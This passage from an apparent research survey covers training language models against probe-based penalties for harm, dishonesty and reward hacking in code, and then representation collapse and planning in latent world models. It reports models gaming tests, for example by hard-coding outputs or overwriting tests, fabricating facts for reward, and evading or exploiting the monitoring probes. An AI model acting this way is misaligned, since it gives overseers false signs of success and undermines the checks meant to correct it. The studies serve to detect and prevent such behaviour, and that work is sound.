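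*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this remedy on two models that usually comply with harmful requests, a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour and Mistral 7B. Both were trained with a gradient through live features and a KL penalty that preserved ordinary answers. The probes stayed frozen in one set of runs. In the other, they were trained a little further after every model update, on the current hidden states for the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies.

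With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every model and type of probe. Refitted probes reduced harmfulness substantially, with little loss of other abilities. A separate experiment on dishonesty tested whether Qwen3-14B, under pressure, contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one refitted linear probe and to 0.75 with several. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the best point in training and to compute the scores.

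Refitting can also fail if training makes harmful and harmless text indistinguishable in the model's hidden states, but that did not happen here. New probes trained on the final models had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, the new probes had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. This may not hold under stronger training, since other research has found that models trained against detectors sometimes learn to evade them.

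Even refitted probes did not detect poor-quality replies. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies to harmful requests, and many replies, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text. The probes had learned to recognize harmful text, but nothing in the loss described a good refusal. In the honesty experiment, the replies remained coherent and relevant, perhaps because an honest answer is closer to what the model would write anyway.

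Refitting also reuses the original labels. It can track a known kind of harm as the representation changes, but it adds no information about kinds of harm missing from the labelled replies.

### Penalties on cheating in code

Reward hacking is a natural use for probes, because the ordinary reward comes from a test that a model can game. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, computed a penalty from the hidden states that Qwen3-8B produces anyway while it writes a program. They trained the probes on labelled attempts at cheating, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, and counted failed attempts too. The reward was

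$$R - \lambda \psi$$

where $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and $\psi$ is the probe's score, between 0 and 1. The prompts allowed shortcuts, because the model rarely took them otherwise. The table gives results on new problems after one version of the training, in which some problems had a wrong visible test that only a cheat could pass.

| Weight of the penalty | Cheating, as a share of passes | Honest passes, as a share of attempts |
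|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 2.7% | 27.4% |

A cheating solution that passes the tests and gets the highest probe score receives a reward of $1 - \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the reward is 0.5, which is still higher than the zero for an honest failure, so training continues to favour cheating even when the probe detects it. At $\lambda = 10$ the reward is −9.

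Across all settings with $\lambda$ of 2 or 10, cheating fell from 82–91% of passes to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. The share of attempts that were honest and passed hidden tests rose from 3–6% to about 16–19%, so the gain extended beyond the visible tests. In Qwen3-14B, a penalty from a probe on the model's own hidden states lowered the cheating share from 95.9% to 4.0%.

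A heavy penalty can also reduce the reward for honest work. At $\lambda = 10$, a probe score of 0.1 cancels the whole reward for an honest pass. The rise in honest passes suggests that this didn't happen too often. In longer runs at this weight, cheating stayed at 0.8% of passes, and honest passes made up 19.9% of attempts. With a different penalty, which used a probe on the model's answer to a question about its honesty, honest passes made up 26.2% of attempts, although the difference was within the margin of error.

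These probes stayed accurate as the model changed, even though they used live features. A penalty based on word frequencies lost accuracy. By step 240, its AUC on the model's passing programs had dropped from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating was back to 46% of passes in training. A hidden-state probe that played no part in that run still flagged 96% of the cheats, so held-out features revealed errors that the training signal had stopped detecting.

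The probes also made errors. When Jiang and colleagues left some kinds of cheating out of the labels, the probes detected unfamiliar shortcuts in the solution with an AUC of 0.99, but their AUC for test tampering was only 0.76 to 0.82. On a different set of programming problems, the version of the probe that had looked best on the original problems scored 0.634, while another version scored 0.917.

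### When the probe has learned from other tasks

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) had much less success with a simple penalty in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks, each with a loophole in its reward that no prompt encouraged the model to use. In a coding task, the model's program could overwrite its own tests. In a medical task, the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In a biography task, it earned more for listing many facts than it lost for making some up. The probes were trained on other datasets and used live features, with a threshold that flagged 5% of acceptable outputs in validation.

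In the programming task, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the model's honest performance was slightly worse than before training. To see what had changed, Wong and colleagues scored the same outputs using hidden states from both the original model and the trained model. At first the model exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Its hidden states shifted only after cheating had become common, so that the same text received a lower score. The reward therefore changed the representation even though no gradient passed through the probe.

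Simulated detectors support the argument about patterns in the misses. Wong and colleagues randomly flipped some of the true labels to make detectors that were 70% or 90% accurate but had no consistent weakness. These did at least as well as real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving performance. A developer who knows only a probe's accuracy before training can't tell whether its mistakes are scattered and harmless.

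False alarms reduce the reward for honest work. A program in this task earned 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the standard penalty for being flagged was 3 points. If honest attempts pass 35% of the time, they earn 1.55 points on average. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of them lowers that average by 0.3, or about a fifth, to 1.25. If it also catches 90% of cheats, cheating earns 0.8 on average, so honest attempts still earn more.

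Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more, but when the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and had twice the standard weight, 40% of runs ended with a model that wrote only wrong answers. Dropping flagged attempts from training, rather than penalising them, prevented the shift in hidden states, but the model could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes.

Training data probably explains much of the difference from HACKTRACE, whose probes learned from labelled cheating on the same kind of task. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of cheating from three of their own unpenalised runs, it suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in new ones. The hidden states still shifted in the new runs, so even that probe might have failed with more training.

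Results on the other two tasks were uneven. For the medical assistant, using a more sensitive threshold, asking easier questions and dropping flagged answers together lowered agreement with wrong diagnoses by 22.4 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while accuracy fell by 1.2 points. For the biographies, similar changes reduced hallucination by only about 9 points, compared with 86 for the best language-model judge.

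The biography probe detected 68% of the false content in its own training data but only about 30% of what emerged during reinforcement learning. The Gemma probes, which were also built to detect false claims, caught 56% to 61% of them even after the model's training. Those probes were trained on Gemma's own answers to similar questions, and they were run on a frozen copy of the model during its training. Giving the biography probe each of these advantages separately would show which one matters more.

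## Learning and planning in a latent space that is itself trained

A *latent world model* learns to represent a scene and, at the same time, to predict how that representation will change after an action. Unlike a probe reward, it often has no outside labels or previously learned features to rely on. A robot can use the model's predictions to compare several plans before it moves.

A model trained this way can achieve a perfect loss by giving every scene the same useless representation. Researchers can now prevent this fairly reliably, but their methods do not determine which details the representation keeps, or how much each detail counts when the robot plans.

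### Why prediction alone leads to collapse

An encoder $f$ turns an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, into a vector called an embedding. A predictor $g$ takes the embedding and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next embedding. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\| g(f(o_t), a_t) - f(o_{t+1}) \|^2\big]$$

If $f(o) = c$ for every observation and $g(c, a) = c$ for every action, then

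$$\mathcal{L} = \| c - c \|^2 = 0$$

If the encoder maps every input to the same embedding, the predictor can match it exactly and the squared error is zero. This *representation collapse* is therefore a global minimum of the loss. An informative encoder usually has a higher loss, because some of what it encodes is unpredictable. Moving only partway toward collapse also lowers the loss. If the encoder shrinks all its embeddings to a tenth of their size and the predictor adjusts, the loss falls a hundredfold, although the model has learned nothing. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes a partial form of collapse, in which the embeddings vary along only a few directions.

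### Remedies and what each guarantees

BYOL and SimSiam, two methods for learning image features, apply a stop-gradient to the target embedding. BYOL also computes the target with a slowly moving copy of the encoder. Under both methods, a collapsed encoder has zero loss and zero gradient. The training updates usually lead to a different solution, but the loss doesn't rule out collapse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods do not in general minimise any well-defined objective, which limits how far they can be analysed theoretically.

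VICReg adds a penalty to the loss when an entry of the embedding varies too little across a batch, and another when two entries are correlated. An encoder with constant output therefore has a high loss. But an encoder that outputs only +1 or −1 in each entry can avoid both penalties, so the embedding may still be very coarse.

LeJEPA constrains the whole distribution of embeddings. Its penalty, SIGReg, projects the embeddings onto many random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard normal distribution. If the projections match in every direction, the embeddings have an *isotropic* Gaussian distribution, with equal variance in all directions, and cannot have collapsed. Training checks only a limited number of directions at each step and draws new ones at the next. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this distribution is the best for probes when developers don't know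 the later tasks. For linear probes, the proof compares embeddings that contain the same features in different proportions, so it does not establish which features the encoder should keep.

Suppose a scene contains a fan that turns steadily and a cup that people bump at random, and the embedding is a single number. The encoder can convert either the fan's angle or the cup's position to a standard normal distribution, which satisfies SIGReg. The prediction loss is zero if it encodes the fan and higher if it encodes the cup, so the best encoder under this loss ignores the cup, even if a robot later has to pick it up. A longer embedding can encode both, but the loss still favours whatever is easiest to predict.

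Once the encoder leaves out the cup, the targets do too. The prediction loss then doesn't reward encoding the cup again, unless the cup helps predict something else. This could entrench the omission, but none of the experiments below measured how hard it is to restore a missing detail.

### Planning by reward or by distance to a goal

Dreamer, a family of world models, learns its latent states by reconstructing the observations. This prevents collapse because a decoder cannot produce different images from one constant vector. Dreamer also predicts rewards, and it learns to act by simulating sequences of latent states and favouring actions with a high predicted total reward. MuZero and TD-MPC2 do not reconstruct observations. Both predict the reward and the *value*, the total reward expected from a state onward, and TD-MPC2 also predicts its own next embedding.

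Other models need no reward. The user supplies an image of the goal, $o_g$, and the planner searches for the actions whose predicted final embedding $\hat z_T$ is closest to the goal's:

$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \big\| \hat z_T - f(o_g) \big\|$$

During planning, the robot's actions depend on a distance between features. If an upright cup and a cup on its side have almost the same embedding, the planner scores the two outcomes almost equally.

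*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested this approach on real robot arms. It first trained a video encoder to predict the features of missing parts of videos, using targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. It then froze the encoder, so that it could not collapse later, and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot video. At each step, the planner sampled 800 candidate plans, refined them over ten rounds and carried out the first action of the best one.

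The system was tested in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. Octo, the comparison model, learned to imitate robot demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
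| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a system with no reward and no training in either laboratory. But for picking and placing, the researchers supplied images of two intermediate goals and fixed in advance when to switch between them. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The box results are odd because placing a box requires grasping it first. The exact rates therefore probably depend a lot on how the researchers set up each task.

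The intermediate images may matter a lot. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a later version, V-JEPA 2.1, on sixteen simulated tasks, and also replaced the learned predictor with the simulator. The world model could guide planning only when the target was close to the end of the imagined trajectory.

### Details that the embedding keeps but the distance barely counts

LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together, using the prediction loss and SIGReg. In a task where an agent pushes a block, linear probes on the model's embeddings recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.99 and its angle with a correlation of 0.90.

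Distances in a trained latent space can still be badly wrong. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined a case where one plan left a cube 10 cm from its goal, while another would have left it 1.5 cm away. When they ran both plans in a simulator and encoded the actual outcomes, the squared latent distance to the goal was 207 for the bad plan and 345 for the good one, so the planner would prefer the bad plan even with perfect predictions. In another case, the encoder ranked the actual outcomes correctly, but the predictor reversed the ranking.

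In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) measured how well distances between LeWorldModel's embeddings tracked differences in task-relevant state, such as the cube's position. The rank correlation was 0.00 for the cube task and 0.13 for the block-pushing task, although probes could recover most of that state accurately.

They explain this with an example in which $d_q$ of the embedding's $d_z$ entries encode the task state, on a scale $\alpha$, and the rest encode unrelated things on a scale of 1. A probe can recover the state perfectly, because it can multiply those entries by any number. But the correlation between squared distances in the embedding and in the state is only

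$$\rho = \Big(1 + \frac{d_z - d_q}{\alpha^4 d_q}\Big)^{-1/2}$$

LeWorldModel's embeddings have 192 entries. If two of them encode the task state on the same scale as the others, as SIGReg encourages, the correlation is 0.10. At half that scale, it is 0.026. Real encoders don't separate information this neatly, but the example shows that using SIGReg to prevent collapse can leave the important details with little weight.

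Hu and colleagues then added a loss, SCALE, that makes distances between embeddings correlate with distances between states. As a control, they trained another version to predict the state from its embedding, which makes the state easier to decode but doesn't necessarily change the distances much. The table gives average planning success with one of their two search methods.

| Task | LeWorldModel | With SCALE | With state prediction |
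|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 63.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Reaching with an arm | 78.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Moving a cube | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.4% |
| Crossing two rooms | 82.5% | 92.7% | 83.3% |
| Solving a maze | 80.9% | 83.4% | 78.7% |

SCALE helped on all five tasks and beat the control on four. It needs outside information, though, because the developers choose which state variables matter.

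Changing only the planner can also help. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel in the two-room task. The squared distance between embeddings stopped rising once two positions were about 80 units apart and decreased slightly when they were more than 120 units apart, so moving away from a distant goal could look like progress. A probe could still read the position from the embedding almost perfectly. Singh left the model unchanged and replaced the planner's distance with a learned estimate of how many steps separate two images. Success on distant goals rose from 13 to 49 of 50 attempts.

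The new measure was less accurate about physical distance than a position probe, but planning with it succeeded more often (98% against 88%), probably because it assigned larger distances to goals behind the dividing wall. On the original authors' released weights, the position probe did better. It raised success from 14% to 70%, while a learned estimate raised it only to 34%, because that model's predicted embeddings differed more from real ones. The study shows that the distance measure can be the main obstacle, but it covers one simple environment with one training run per model, so it can't show that this is usually the case.

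Some distances also fail to reflect whether an action can be undone. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, Hu (2026) trained encoders on a cup that a hard push can tip over. A moving copy, VICReg and LeWorldModel all prevented collapse, but the resulting encoders mixed tipped cups with upright ones. When the goal was forty steps away, planning failed in 38% to 52% of trials. Hu's alternative trains the encoder to pick which of several states comes later in the same recording, using a distance that can differ in the two directions. An encoder that gave every state the same features would do no better than chance, so this loss needs no separate remedy for collapse. An upright cup never follows a tipped one in the recordings, so the distance from tipped to upright becomes large, and planning failures stayed near zero.

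### Small objects that disappear

There is less evidence of encoders omitting an object altogether. The clearest case is in *Masked World Models for Visual Control* (2022), where a robot arm had to reach a position marked by a red block, and DreamerV2's predicted frames failed to capture where the block was. Reconstruction does not prevent this error, because a small object contributes little to the loss. An 8-by-8-pixel block fills about 0.1% of a 256-by-256-pixel image.

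*IntPhys 2* (2025) found something similar in Cosmos, a video generator. A small ball vanished from the model's reconstructions after a few frames, though it was still visible in the input. The researchers suggest that the ball's size was the cause but call this speculative. Both findings come from inspecting example frames, so they don't show how often such omissions happen.

An object can also disappear during prediction. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) found that when something hid a ball but left the rest of the frame visible, the ball disappeared from video world models' predictions within 0.8 seconds. A better encoder alone might not fix this.

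### When a model can safely discard information

Discarding details is harmless if they never affect what the agent should do. The theory of *bisimulation* makes this exact. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same expected reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves equivalent. A graded version measures how far two states are from this:

$$d(s, s') = \max_a \Big( |r(s, a) - r(s', a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s, a),\, P(\cdot \mid s', a)\big) \Big)$$

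Here $r$ is the expected reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $\gamma < 1$ discounts later rewards. $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The best achievable values of two states, $V^*(s)$ and $V^*(s')$, differ by at most $d(s, s')$. The proof is by induction on the number of steps the values look ahead, starting from values of zero. If the bound holds for $n$ steps, it also holds for $n + 1$, because the difference in immediate rewards is at most the first term of $d$ and the difference in later values is at most the second. States at distance zero can therefore share an embedding without loss of reward. Hu and colleagues mention DBC, a method that trains embeddings so that the distances between them match $d$.

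*Value equivalence* is a weaker requirement. A model satisfies it if, for a chosen set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and a chosen set of value functions $v$, the model and the real world give the same expected $r + \gamma v(s')$, where $s'$ is now the next state. The model can get everything else about the next state wrong. MuZero is similar in that it is trained to predict rewards and values without reconstructing images.

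Both guarantees depend on the reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward for putting any cup on a table. Red and blue cups are then bisimilar, so the encoder can merge them. If it does, and the developers later want red cups on the left and blue ones on the right, no policy that relies on this encoder can do better than chance when the colours are equally common. Similarly, if the reward doesn't depend on a vase in the robot's way, the encoder can leave out the vase, provided that breaking it doesn't affect later rewards.

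Value equivalence also depends on which policies are considered. If training covers only robots that walk, a model can treat wet and dry floors the same and still be value equivalent for walking policies. A planner that considers running will choose it on wet floors too, because the model predicts no fall. Bisimulation over all actions would separate the two floors, but a learned approximation can only reflect actions and states that the data cover.

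*TaskSense* (2026) describes reward prediction alone as a weak signal that often fails to teach an encoder rich visual features. *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space* (2021) combined reward prediction with prediction of the model's own latent states, and found that giving the reward loss more weight helped the encoder focus on the agent instead of the background.

A model like V-JEPA 2 has no such guarantee for any task, because it is trained without rewards. A goal specified by an image can also depend on any visible detail, so an encoder must keep every visible detail to be safe for all possible goals.

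### Reasoning in vectors with a reward on the answer

In *latent reasoning*, a language model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. In *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to take six such steps before answering a mathematics problem, then applied GRPO with rewards for a correct final answer and the right format.

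This reward avoids part of the problem because it never measures a distance between hidden states. Making all the vectors the same earns no reward unless the answer is right, and the model will probably lose reward if the vectors omit a number the answer depends on. But a correct answer earns full reward even if the steps behind it were faulty, and people cannot read those steps to check them.

The reward also gives little guidance about the steps. They have no token probabilities, so Özeren and Assenmacher left them out of the GRPO loss. GRPO raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, only from 8.5% to 9.2%, compared with 22.0% to 38.7% for a version of the model that reasoned in words.

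They therefore tried scoring the vectors directly. They added a small layer that learned to predict from each latent step whether the answer would be correct, then trained the model to raise that prediction, passing the gradient through the model's live features. Training was unstable. When they froze the added layer, the loss fell steadily but accuracy did not improve, partly because the layer's predictions became outdated as the model changed and partly because the model learned to raise its score without reasoning any better.
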